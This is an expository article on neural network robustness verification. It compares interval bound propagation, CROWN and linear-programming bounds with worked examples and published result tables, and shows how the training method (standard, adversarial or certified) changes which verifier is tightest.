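# How a Network's Training Method Changes Which Incomplete Verifier Looks Tightest

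## Interval, CROWN and linear-programming bounds, and the ways networks are trained

Neural network verification tries to prove facts about what a trained network can output. Most often the goal is to prove robustness, which means that no small change to an input alters the network's answer. The field grew up around adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes deliberately chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer, often a confident one. Finding an adversarial example shows that the network is not robust at that input, but a failed search gives little evidence that it is robust, which is why people want proofs.

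Exact proofs take a lot of computation, so most practical methods instead compute a bound, which is a limit that the output cannot cross but may never come near. These methods, called incomplete verifiers, can prove that a network has a property, but they may fail to do so even when the property holds, because their bounds are loose. Researchers usually rank incomplete verifiers by how tight their bounds are, but the ranking changes with the method used to train the network.

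### The robustness question

A classifier f outputs one score per class, and an input x₀ has true class y. An adversary may change every coordinate of x₀ by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The permitted inputs form a box around x₀, called an l-infinity ball. For images with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, a radius of 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

For each wrong class i, the margin is the true class's score minus the other's:

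mᵢ(x) = f_y(x) − fᵢ(x)

The network is robust at x₀ if every margin stays positive over the whole box. Verifying this means finding each margin's minimum over the box and checking that it is positive.

The networks here alternate affine layers, which compute Wx + b, with the activation function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The ReLUs make the minimisation hard because each one is either on or off, which doubles the number of possible combinations. The exact problem is NP-complete. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, noted that Reluplex, an early exact solver, can take several hours on one input to a network of 300 neurons.

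An incomplete verifier replaces each minimum with a lower bound that takes less computation to find. If every margin has a positive lower bound, the verifier certifies the input. If some bound is negative, the result is "unknown", because the network may be vulnerable there or the bound may be loose. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes branch and bound as splitting an undecided problem into cases, for instance one with a given ReLU on and one with it off, and computing new bounds for each case until it reaches an answer or runs out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines this splitting with fast incomplete bounds.

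Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a verifier proves the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, and verified error is one minus that share. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, pointed out that verified error depends on the bounding method as well as the network and the perturbation radius. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, define certified accuracy as what a complete verifier can establish. Two papers can therefore correctly report different certified accuracies for the same network.

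### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, carries one lower and one upper number per neuron through the layers. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, lay out the arithmetic. The starting interval for each input coordinate runs from ε below its value in x₀ to ε above it. At an affine layer, describe the incoming box by its centre c, halfway between the lower and upper numbers, and its radius r, half the distance between them. The outgoing box then has

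centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. The absolute values appear because the worst case for an outgoing neuron pushes each incoming one to whichever end of its interval does the most harm. ReLU never decreases, so the next step simply applies it to both ends: an interval [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. These two steps repeat up to the final layer.

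Gowal and colleagues fold the subtraction f_y − fᵢ into the last weight matrix and bound the margin directly. This gives a tighter bound than bounding each score separately and subtracting the other class's highest score from the true class's lowest. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand. Let x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 1, and let

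z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1.5 and z₂ = x₁,

with a₁ = ReLU(z₁), a₂ = ReLU(z₂) and a single margin m = a₁ − a₂ + 0.6. The intervals for z₁ and z₂ are [−0.5, 3.5] and [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs they become [0, 3.5] and [0, 1]. The lower bound on the margin is thus 0 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and IBP cannot certify the input.

Yet the network is robust there. Since x₂ is at least −1, z₁ exceeds z₂ by at least 0.5, so a₁ is never smaller than a₂ and the true minimum of the margin is 0.6. The IBP bound of −0.4 corresponds to a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1 at once, which no input produces. The bound is loose because IBP lets the two neurons vary independently, even though each hidden interval is exact.

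### CROWN

CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, tracks some of that dependence. It bounds each activation function with two straight lines, called bounding lines, one below and one above the function over the range of inputs the neuron can receive. To draw them, it needs a range [l, u] for every hidden neuron. These ranges are called intermediate bounds. DeepPoly, developed by a different group, is nearly the same method.

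What the lines look like depends on the range. Lyu and colleagues call a ReLU dead if its range is entirely non-positive (u ≤ 0), alive if its range is entirely non-negative (l ≥ 0), and unstable if the range contains both signs. A dead ReLU outputs 0 throughout, and an alive one outputs its input unchanged. In both cases the function is already a straight line on the range, so the upper and lower bounding lines coincide with it and nothing is lost. Only an unstable neuron has a kink inside its range, and only there does CROWN have to approximate. Its upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

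a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line can be a ≥ αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. By default, CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU for each neuron, which is a sensible heuristic but does not guarantee the tightest final bound.

Then comes backward substitution. The margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's activations. For a lower bound, CROWN replaces each activation by its lower line where its coefficient is positive and by its upper line where the coefficient is negative. The result is linear in the inputs to those ReLUs, hence linear in the activations one layer further back, and the replacement can start again. At the input layer there remains a single inequality, m(x) ≥ w·x + d, whose minimum over the box has a closed form:

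w·x₀ + d − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w.

In the small network both neurons are unstable. The first has range [−0.5, 3.5], so its default lower line is a₁ ≥ z₁. The second has range [−1, 1], and its upper line is a₂ ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2. Substituting gives

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 1.5) − (x₁ + 1)/2 + 0.6 = 0.5x₁ + x₂ + 1.6,

and the minimum over the box is 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1. CROWN certifies the input that IBP could not. The gain comes from the x₁ terms, which partly cancel before anyone takes a worst case. IBP takes the worst case at every layer and leaves nothing to cancel.

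Most of standard CROWN's computation goes into the intermediate bounds, because it runs a backward pass for each hidden layer as well as one for the output. For L layers of n neurons, the time grows as L²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. On a small classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, Lyu and colleagues measured 0.25 seconds per image for CROWN and 0.006 for IBP. Memory is a bigger problem than time on convolutional networks. Lyu and colleagues' CROWN runs needed over 12 GB for a single image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, on a network of only four layers.

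Two variants of CROWN trade speed against tightness. CROWN-IBP takes its intermediate bounds from IBP and makes only the final backward pass, which is faster but gives looser bounds. α-CROWN improves the slopes α by gradient descent, which is slower but usually gives tighter bounds. LeCates and Wu (2026) describe both variants in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* and explain that better intermediate bounds leave fewer neurons unstable and make the lines fit more closely around those that remain.

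### The triangle linear program

CROWN has to commit to one lower line for each unstable neuron. The triangle relaxation, which Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, put forward, needs no such choice. Over a range [l, u] that contains zero, the graph of ReLU is a bent line, and the smallest convex region that holds it is a triangle with three sides:

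a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The triangle LP encodes affine layers and stable neurons as exact equations. All its constraints are linear, so a standard solver can find the lowest margin over all values that satisfy them.

For the small network, the LP's lower bound is 0.35, reached at x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = −1. At that input the constraints allow a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.25, although the second neuron actually outputs 0. The remaining gap to the true minimum of 0.6 arises because the triangle relaxation includes points that are not on the ReLU's graph.

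The tightest version of the method also computes the intermediate bounds with linear programs. It solves two for every hidden neuron, then one for each wrong class. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, ran it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks using a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. Few users would spend that much computation on a certificate, so the LP has mainly been used to measure the most that any faster method of the same family could gain.

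### The expected order

On the small network, IBP gave a bound of −0.4, CROWN 0.1 and the LP 0.35. This is the expected order, with tighter bounds taking more computation. Current papers still present this kind of ranking as a fact about the methods. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), for example, ranks IBP as fastest and loosest, then DeepPoly, then α-CROWN as slower and tightest.

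The LP bound is provably at least as tight as CROWN's. The triangle for an unstable neuron lies between CROWN's two bounding lines, whichever slope CROWN picks, so every combination of values that the LP permits also satisfies CROWN's inequalities. The LP's minimum therefore cannot be lower than CROWN's bound. Salman and colleagues show that CROWN is a greedy, approximate way to solve a relaxed problem of this kind. The LP is also at least as tight as IBP, because the triangle fits inside the rectangle that IBP draws around the ReLU. The LP gives the tightest bound possible only among methods that relax each neuron over its own input range. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, a 2020 paper, gives a strictly tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time.

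No such argument shows that CROWN is always at least as tight as IBP. Lyu and colleagues proved that CROWN is never looser than IBP if each of its bounding lines is at least as tight as the constant lines a = ReLU(l) and a = ReLU(u) that IBP implicitly uses. CROWN's default lower line does not always meet that condition, because with α = 1 it is below zero for negative z, while the constant line stays at zero.

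The evidence that CROWN is tighter than IBP is empirical. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) write in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that strict tightness can be proved for only a few pairs of relaxations, and that for most others there is a consistent empirical understanding of which is tighter. They measure tightness by plotting the share of inputs each method certifies against the perturbation radius and taking the area under the curve. On a single MNIST classifier with standard training, IBP scored 0.73 and CROWN 3.36, though they warn that the figure varies with the network and how it is trained.

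### Standard, adversarial and certified training

Standard training, which some papers call natural, normal or nominal, minimises the average loss on clean inputs. The usual loss is cross-entropy, and one can write it entirely in terms of the margins:

ℓ(m) = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Larger margins mean a smaller loss. Nothing in this objective refers to perturbed inputs, and nothing in it rewards a network for being easy to verify.

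Adversarial training tries to minimise the worst-case loss inside the box. Finding that loss exactly takes too much computation, so at every step the trainer attacks the network and trains on the input the attack finds. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input a little in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back into the box if it has left. The loss at the resulting point can be no higher than the true worst case, so the method minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Reducing this lower bound does not guarantee that the worst case also falls, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) stress in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. In practice, networks trained this way resist attacks well, but Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*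 that they are generally hard to verify.

Certified training comes at the worst case from above. It runs an incomplete verifier inside the training loop and minimises a loss computed from the verifier's bounds. An early version, by Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, used a convex region that contains every output the perturbed inputs can reach. The step from bounds to loss is short. Since ℓ falls as any margin rises, putting the margins' lower bounds into ℓ gives a number at least as large as the worst loss in the box. Gowal and colleagues took those lower bounds from IBP and minimised a weighted sum,

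κ · ℓ(m(x)) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(m_IBP(x, ε)),

where m(x) holds the margins on the clean input and m_IBP(x, ε) their IBP lower bounds over the box. They started with κ = 1 and lowered it gradually to 1/2, while raising ε from zero to its target. The gradual schedule matters because IBP bounds are very loose early in training, and training on them alone frequently diverges.

IBP is fast enough for this role. Training a small MNIST network took Gowal and colleagues 1.5 seconds per pass over the data with the standard loss, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with a seven-step PGD attack, while a later version of Wong and Kolter's method needed two minutes. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best certified training methods of 2026 still rely on IBP, and the recent ones combine it with an adversarial loss.

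PGD also serves as a test after training, and the result puts an upper limit on certified accuracy. A verifier that makes no false claims cannot certify an input on which an attack has succeeded. Certified accuracy is therefore at most the share of inputs on which the network is truly robust, and that share is at most the accuracy under PGD. When the two measured figures lie far apart, the attack may be too weak, the verifier too loose, or both. Weak attacks do occur. Gowal and colleagues show a digit that their network still read as an eight after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, although exhaustive search found a permitted change that turned it into a two. When the figures lie close together, they pin down the truth. For an IBP-trained network on reduced-size ImageNet photographs at ε = 1/255, the PGD error was 90.88% and the verified error 93.87%, so the true robust error lies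 between them. (The same network misclassified 84.04% of clean images, a reminder that a tight bound and a good classifier are different things.)

The size of the gap thus depends on the verifier, and the small network shows that it also depends on the weights. Lowering the bias of its second neuron by 1 gives z₂ = x₁ − 1, which makes that neuron inactive across the whole box. The true minimum of the margin is still 0.6, and the IBP bound now equals it, while the CROWN bound with default lines stays at 0.1. Changing this one parameter reverses which method is tighter, and training sets millions of them.

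## How the verifiers rank on adversarially trained and certifiably trained networks

Gowal and colleagues, whose 2018 paper made IBP a practical training method, wrote in its abstract that the IBP bound "can be quite weak for general networks", but that with a suitable loss and schedule a network adapts until the bound is tight. This surprised them because earlier results had suggested that higher certified accuracy would need verifiers that use more computation.

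### IBP against exact verification

Gowal and colleagues tested the second half of their claim by running an exact verifier on networks they had trained with IBP. Earlier papers had found that training on one verifier's bounds makes a network easy to verify only with that verifier, so the team wanted a test that favoured no training method. They used a mixed-integer program (MIP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here each of those variables is 0 if a ReLU is off and 1 if it is on, which makes the encoding exact. The solver had ten minutes per test input. If it ran out of time, they tried a linear-programming relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the input as an error. The MIP figures can therefore slightly overstate the true error.

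| IBP-trained network, test radius | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, MIP | Error under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 2.11% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 3.90% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 6.12% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 10.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 45.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 65.23% |

In five of the six rows, IBP's verified error is less than one percentage point above the solver's, even though IBP uses only two forward passes and the solver searches for up to ten minutes. The exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the gap is 5.9 points. That network also had the smallest training radius of the group, which fits the later finding in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) that the gain in tightness depends mostly on the size of the input region propagated during training.

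None of these rows tests the first half of the claim, that IBP is weak on general networks. On networks with standard or adversarial training, even the exact solver reached only trivial bounds in the time allowed. For example, one PGD-trained MNIST network had an error of only 1.34% under attack at radius 0.1, but the solver still produced only a trivial bound for it.

Standard networks are a poor test of a verifier's looseness because they are not robust on many inputs. Gowal and colleagues' standard MNIST network had a PGD error of 27.72% at radius 0.1 and 99.57% at radius 0.2, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 0.43% of the test set at the larger radius. Adversarially trained networks are more informative because they resist attacks on more inputs, which leaves more inputs that a verifier could certify.

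The 2018 paper's direct evidence that IBP bounds can be loose is an illustration using a toy network. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons on 13 points, and drew the IBP box around the region of outputs that perturbed inputs actually reach. The box is far too large at first and shrinks towards the region during training. Zhang and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2019. They described IBP bounds as very loose on randomly initialised and standard networks, and found that CROWN-IBP gave much tighter bounds than IBP early in a certified training run.

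### Seven architectures, each trained two ways

In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) trained each of seven CIFAR-10 architectures twice at a radius of 8/255, once with PGD adversarial training and once with CROWN-IBP training. Three of the architectures were fully connected and four were convolutional, with between 50 and about 200,000 neurons. CROWN-IBP training comes from Zhang and colleagues, who describe a schedule that begins with CROWN-IBP bounds in the loss and gradually replaces them with IBP bounds.

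Li and colleagues then ran 17 verifiers on all 14 networks. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for five of the verifiers, with accuracy under a PGD attack as the upper limit. The LP verifier is the more compute-intensive version, which uses linear programs for the intermediate bounds as well as the final ones.

| Training, then verifier | Full A | Full B | Full C | Conv A | Conv B | Conv C | Conv D |
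|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD: IBP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD: CROWN-IBP | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD: CROWN | 15 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD: LP | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD: MIP | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD: accuracy under attack | 22 | 23 | 19 | 34 | 33 | 36 | 41 |
| CROWN-IBP: IBP | 27 | 25 | 30 | 34 | 35 | 38 | 28 |
| CROWN-IBP: CROWN-IBP | 27 | 22 | 28 | 34 | 31 | 32 | 25 |
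| CROWN-IBP: CROWN | 27 | 20 | 22 | 33 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP: LP | 27 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP: MIP | 27 | 25 | 0 | 34 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP: accuracy under attack | 28 | 26 | 34 | 34 | 39 | 40 | 31 |

The ranking of the three cheap verifiers reverses. On the PGD-trained networks, CROWN certifies at least as many images as CROWN-IBP, which certifies at least as many as IBP. On the CROWN-IBP-trained networks the order runs the other way. There are ties, but no column breaks either pattern. (Pooling the two halves into one average would hide it.)

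IBP certifies no images on any PGD-trained network. On the certifiably trained networks it certifies 25 to 38% of images, always within four percentage points of the accuracy under attack. That accuracy is the upper limit for any verifier, so no verifier could certify more than four additional images on any of these networks. On Conv A, IBP reaches the limit.

A zero in the table can come from loose bounds or from slow computation, because Li and colleagues gave each verifier 60 seconds per image and counted a timeout as a failure to certify. The rest of the table often shows which. With that limit, running one verifier on all 14 networks took about a day.

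On the PGD-trained copy of Full A, the exact solver proved that 19 of the same 100 images were robust, and IBP proved none of them. IBP is far too fast to have timed out, so its bounds there were loose. On the PGD-trained copies of Full C, Conv C and Conv D, all the verifiers scored zero. The true robust accuracy of those networks could be anywhere from 0 to the accuracy under attack, so those three columns can't be used to rank the verifiers.

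The LP scores zero on the certifiably trained networks because it is too slow. Its bounds are at least as tight as IBP's, so with enough time it would have certified at least the 28 to 38% that IBP did. Li and colleagues note that this version of the LP takes several hours to several days per input on a typical CIFAR-10 network.

CROWN's zeros on the certifiably trained Conv C and Conv D probably also reflect its running time, at least in part. The nearly identical DeepPoly matches CROWN's score in 13 of the 14 columns, but on Conv C it certifies 7% where CROWN certifies none. Wong and Kolter's verifier, which Li and colleagues class as equally tight, certifies 7% on Conv C and 5% on Conv D. A faster implementation of CROWN might score above zero on some of these networks. LeCates and Wu's 2026 tool Luna, for example, runs IBP first and then runs CROWN's backward passes only on neurons that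 IBP leaves unstable, so its running time also depends on how many such neurons the trained network has.

The comparison on the certifiably trained Full B is the least exposed to this problem. IBP, the LP and the exact solver each certified 25% of images there, and CROWN certified 20%. The LP needs much more computation than CROWN and finished on at least 25 images, so CROWN almost certainly had time to finish too. CROWN failed to certify at least five images that IBP certified, probably because its bounds are looser.

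Five images is a small number, and the whole table is based on a sample of 100. A share near 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. This sampling error matters more for the absolute percentages than for comparisons between verifiers, since all of them were tested on the same images. The survey's leaderboard, which runs to August 2022, lists a published result of 33.06% for CROWN-IBP training at this radius, so the 38% on Conv C may be partly due to the sample. Differences of one image, such as CROWN's 1% against IBP's 0% on the PGD-trained Conv B, are not meaningful. The pattern across columns is much less likely to be due to chance.

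Li and colleagues conclude that robust training usually raises certified accuracy, but that the verifier has to match the training. Their experiment supports this for one kind of certified training, whose schedule ends on IBP bounds, so it does not show that every certifiably trained network favours IBP.

Current practice mostly fits the pattern. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes IBP as the method of choice for computing bounds during certified training, because it is easier to optimise, while tighter methods are preferred for complete verifiers based on branch and bound. Incomplete checks are a problem for networks trained with IBP alone, because CROWN's verified error can be higher than IBP's, as Lyu and colleagues found. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues used CROWN to evaluate CIFAR-10 networks from four training methods, including plain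 IBP, and gave the accuracy under attack as an upper limit. For the plain IBP network, CROWN may have certified a lower accuracy than IBP would have.

### Eight networks without certified training

At a single fixed radius, IBP scores zero on PGD-trained networks, which doesn't show how far it is behind CROWN. Jovanović and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the area under the certified-accuracy curve, which covers 100 radii per network. They applied this measure to eight networks, none of which had certified training.

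| Network | Training | IBP area | CROWN area | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | standard | 0.73 | 3.36 | 4.6 |
| MNIST, convolutional | PGD, 0.1 | 0.91 | 9.77 | 10.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | PGD, 0.3 | 1.94 | 22.75 | 11.7 |
| MNIST, fully connected | standard | 0.47 | 2.86 | 6.1 |
| MNIST, fully connected | PGD, 0.1 | 0.63 | 6.74 | 10.7 |
| MNIST, fully connected | PGD, 0.3 | 2.22 | 22.63 | 10.2 |
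| FashionMNIST, convolutional | standard | 0.20 | 1.19 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | standard | 0.02 | 0.28 | 14 |

Dividing the area by 100 gives the average certified radius over the test inputs, because each input contributes the range of radii over which the method certifies it. Inputs the method never certifies count as zero. On the convolutional MNIST network with PGD training at 0.3, the average is about 0.019 for IBP and 0.23 for CROWN, or about 5 and 58 brightness steps out of 255.

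Adversarial training raises the scores of both IBP and CROWN, but it raises CROWN's more. When the convolutional MNIST network is trained with PGD at 0.3 instead of standard training, IBP's area grows by a factor of 2.7 and CROWN's by 6.8. IBP's area can grow even if its bounds are no tighter relative to the truth, because a more robust network has inputs that stay correctly classified at larger radii, and even a loose method can certify some of them further out. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* finds that training methods not based on IBP do not increase IBP's tightness, which supports this reading.

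In all eight experiments, CROWN is the tightest method, DeepZ, which bounds each unstable ReLU by two parallel lines, is second, and IBP is last. Jovanović and colleagues describe the relative tightness of the methods as consistent across the experiments, but third and fourth place vary. CROWN-IBP is tighter than hBox, a variant of IBP that keeps the exact relations through stable neurons, on five networks and looser on three. So the ranking depends partly on the network even without certified training.

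CROWN has a large lead over IBP on these networks, but it still certifies few inputs. On the convolutional MNIST network trained with PGD at 0.3, 91.0% of test inputs survive a PGD attack at that radius, but CROWN certifies only 11.9%, the most of any method in the comparison. When Jovanović and colleagues trained the same architecture with IBP, IBP certified 86.8% at the same radius. Changing the training therefore gained about 75 points, compared with at most 11.9 from switching verifiers on the PGD-trained network.

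### How large the gap is

How far IBP falls behind on networks without certified training depends heavily on the measure used. CROWN's average certified radius is about 5 to 14 times IBP's. For comparison, Li and colleagues report that complete verification certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times as large as the full LP does.

The factor of 14 is imprecise because it divides 0.28 by 0.02, and rounding alone would allow anything from 11 to 19. Jovanović and colleagues also spaced their radii about 0.0007 apart, starting from zero, and joined the points with straight lines. Since the CIFAR-10 network classifies 70.0% of clean images correctly, a method that certified nothing at any positive radius on the grid would still score about 0.02. IBP may have certified almost nothing on this network, in which case the ratio means little.

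The gap between IBP and CROWN can disappear when they are compared by certified accuracy at a fixed radius. Both score 0% on three of the PGD-trained networks in Li and colleagues' table.

The gap on standard networks can reach orders of magnitude when measured by the width of the bounds, even though it is only a factor of 5 to 14 when measured by radius. The radius measurement compares the radii at which each method's bound on the margin crosses zero. Widths are compared at a single fixed radius, often one far beyond the point where IBP's bound crossed zero, and the bound has kept falling since.

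Certified accuracy depends only on whether each bound is positive, so it doesn't measure how much tighter one verifier is than another. On an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network, Lyu and colleagues measured a mean lower bound on the margin of 2.1 with IBP, the tighter method, and −12.0 with CROWN-IBP. The mean was about −246,000 with a method that carries linear bounds through every layer and uses CROWN's default bounding lines.

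## Why interval bounds are loose on networks trained in the ordinary way

IBP fails on PGD-trained networks mainly because, at every layer, it takes the absolute value of each weight before adding up the effects of a perturbation. Effects that would have cancelled therefore accumulate.

### Lost cancellation

Take a single input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons,

a₁ = ReLU(x + 2) and a₂ = ReLU(0.9x + 2).

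Their ranges are [1, 3] and [1.1, 2.9], so both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged. If the output is y = a₁ − a₂, then y = 0.1x, and its true range is [−0.1, 0.1].

IBP uses only the intervals for a₁ and a₂. It subtracts the highest a₂ from the lowest a₁ to get 1 − 2.9 = −1.9, and the lowest a₂ from the highest a₁ to get 3 − 1.1 = 1.9. The interval [−1.9, 1.9] is 19 times too wide because each end requires x to be −1 in one neuron and 1 in the other. CROWN substitutes the expressions for a₁ and a₂ before computing bounds, so it gets (x + 2) − (0.9x + 2) = 0.1x, which gives the exact range [−0.1, 0.1].

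If the output is instead y = a₁ + a₂, the true range is [2.1, 5.9], and IBP finds exactly that because both neurons reach their maximum at x = 1 and their minimum at x = −1. The hidden layer is the same as before, and only the sign of one output weight has changed, but the IBP interval is now exact, where before it was 19 times as wide as the true range.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, call this kind of error the dependency problem, a term from the older literature on interval arithmetic.

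### Propagation tightness

The same thing happens on a larger scale in a deep linear network, which is a stack of weight matrices W₁ to W_L with no activation functions. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* compares two boxes around the outputs of such a network. The best box is the smallest one that contains every reachable output. If each input can move by ε, the two boxes share a centre and have radii

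best box: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε

IBP box: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

where ε stands for a vector with the perturbation radius in every entry. The only difference is when the absolute values come in. For the best box, one multiplies the matrices first and removes the signs afterwards. IBP removes the signs from each matrix before multiplying.

A path runs from one input to one output through one neuron per layer, and its strength is the product of the weights along it. For each pair of input and output, the best box uses the absolute value of the sum of all path strengths, while IBP uses the sum of their absolute values. The IBP box can therefore never be smaller than the best box, and the two are equal only if, for each pair, all nonzero path strengths have the same sign. Networks with no negative weights meet this condition, but they are poor classifiers.

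Propagation tightness, or just tightness, is the radius of the best box divided by the radius of the IBP box, computed separately for each output. A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means it is nearly useless. For the difference in the two-neuron example, the path strengths are 1 and −0.9, so the tightness is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. For the sum, they are 1 and 0.9, so the tightness is 1.

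Gowal and colleagues fold the subtraction of two class scores into the last weight matrix. This bypasses the relaxation only at the last layer, so it doesn't recover the weight signs that IBP discards in earlier layers.

ReLU networks are not linear, and computing their best box exactly is intractable for all but small ones. Around almost any input, however, there is a box so small that no ReLU inside it switches on or off. Within that box the network is linear: neurons that are on pass their input through, and neurons that are off drop out. Local tightness is the tightness of this linear network. Formally it is the ratio of the rates at which the two boxes start to grow as ε rises from zero:

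τ(x) = |D_L W_L ⋯ D₁ W₁| 1 / (D_L |W_L| ⋯ D₁ |W₁|) 1

Here each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on at x and a 0 for every neuron that is off, except D_L, which has a 1 for every output. The final 1 is a vector of ones, and the division is entry by entry.

Real perturbation radii are not infinitesimal, so the same paper checked the shortcut against exact tightness, computed with a mixed-integer program, on small convolutional networks trained with either PGD or IBP. On MNIST, with training at radius 0.05, the average relative error was at most 0.5% up to that radius and 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, with training at 0.005, the error stayed below 0.3% for the PGD network, while the shortcut overestimated tightness by about 1.2% for the IBP network. These errors are much smaller than the differences in tightness between training methods, which span orders of magnitude. The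 check does not cover large networks, where the exact computation takes too long.

### Tightness before training

Training starts from random weights, for which the expected tightness of interval bounds has a formula. In a network of two linear layers with d neurons between them, d paths join each input to each output. If every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, the strength of each path is the product of two random weights.

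IBP adds the sizes of these products. The average size of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), so the expected total is (2/π)d, in units of the two layers' standard deviations multiplied together. The best box adds the products with their signs, and most of the total cancels. If one holds the second layer's weights fixed at Y₁, …, Y_d, the signed sum is itself normal with variance Y₁² + ⋯ + Y_d², which is close to d when d is large. The expected size of the sum is thus about √(2/π)·√d. Dividing the two gives

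τ(d) ≈ √(2/π)·√d / ((2/π)d) = √(π/(2d)).

The exact expression is √π·Γ((d+1)/2) / (d·Γ(d/2)), where Γ is the gamma function. It equals 1 at width 1, where there is only one path and nothing to cancel, 0.79 at width 2 and 0.056 at width 500. At that last width, which is roughly that of the second-last layer in a popular seven-layer test network, the IBP box is about 18 times too wide after only two layers. (Strictly, τ(d) is a ratio of average radii, which differs slightly from the average ratio.)

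ReLUs make interval bounds slightly tighter. With random weights, each neuron is off half the time, which halves the number of active paths and multiplies tightness by √2 when the layer is wide. Simulations on MNIST gave a factor of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with the predicted 1.414.

Depth loosens interval bounds far more than width does. Grouping the layers in pairs gives an upper limit of τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋ on the tightness of L layers, where d is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. For six layers with a minimum width of 500, the limit is 0.056³, so the IBP box is at least 5,600 times too wide. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* also measured tightness in untrained convolutional networks built for CIFAR-10, with and without ReLUs. In both kinds, tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with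 depth, as the theory predicts.

The effect of depth is easiest to see with rotations. If a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that encloses it has sides √2 times as long. Rotating and enclosing that new square in the same way gives sides twice as long as the original's. But the original square, rotated twice, is upright again and the same size as at the start, so the final enclosing square is twice as wide as necessary. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analyses this process, known as the wrapping effect, for layers that are random orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection) in n dimensions. Each such layer widens the IBP box by a factor of about √(2n/π). The smallest possible box grows by that factor only once, because a chain of orthogonal maps is also an orthogonal map. With 100 neurons per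 layer and five layers, the IBP box is about 4,000 times as wide as the smallest possible box.

When the widths are equal, the factor √(2n/π) is the reciprocal of √(π/(2d)), the tightness of two Gaussian layers, so both models of an untrained network give the same loss of tightness from a single round of wrapping. In the orthogonal model, the bounds loosen by this factor at every layer after the first. The result for Gaussian layers guarantees only one such factor for every two layers, but the actual loss can be greater.

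### Why smaller weights do not help

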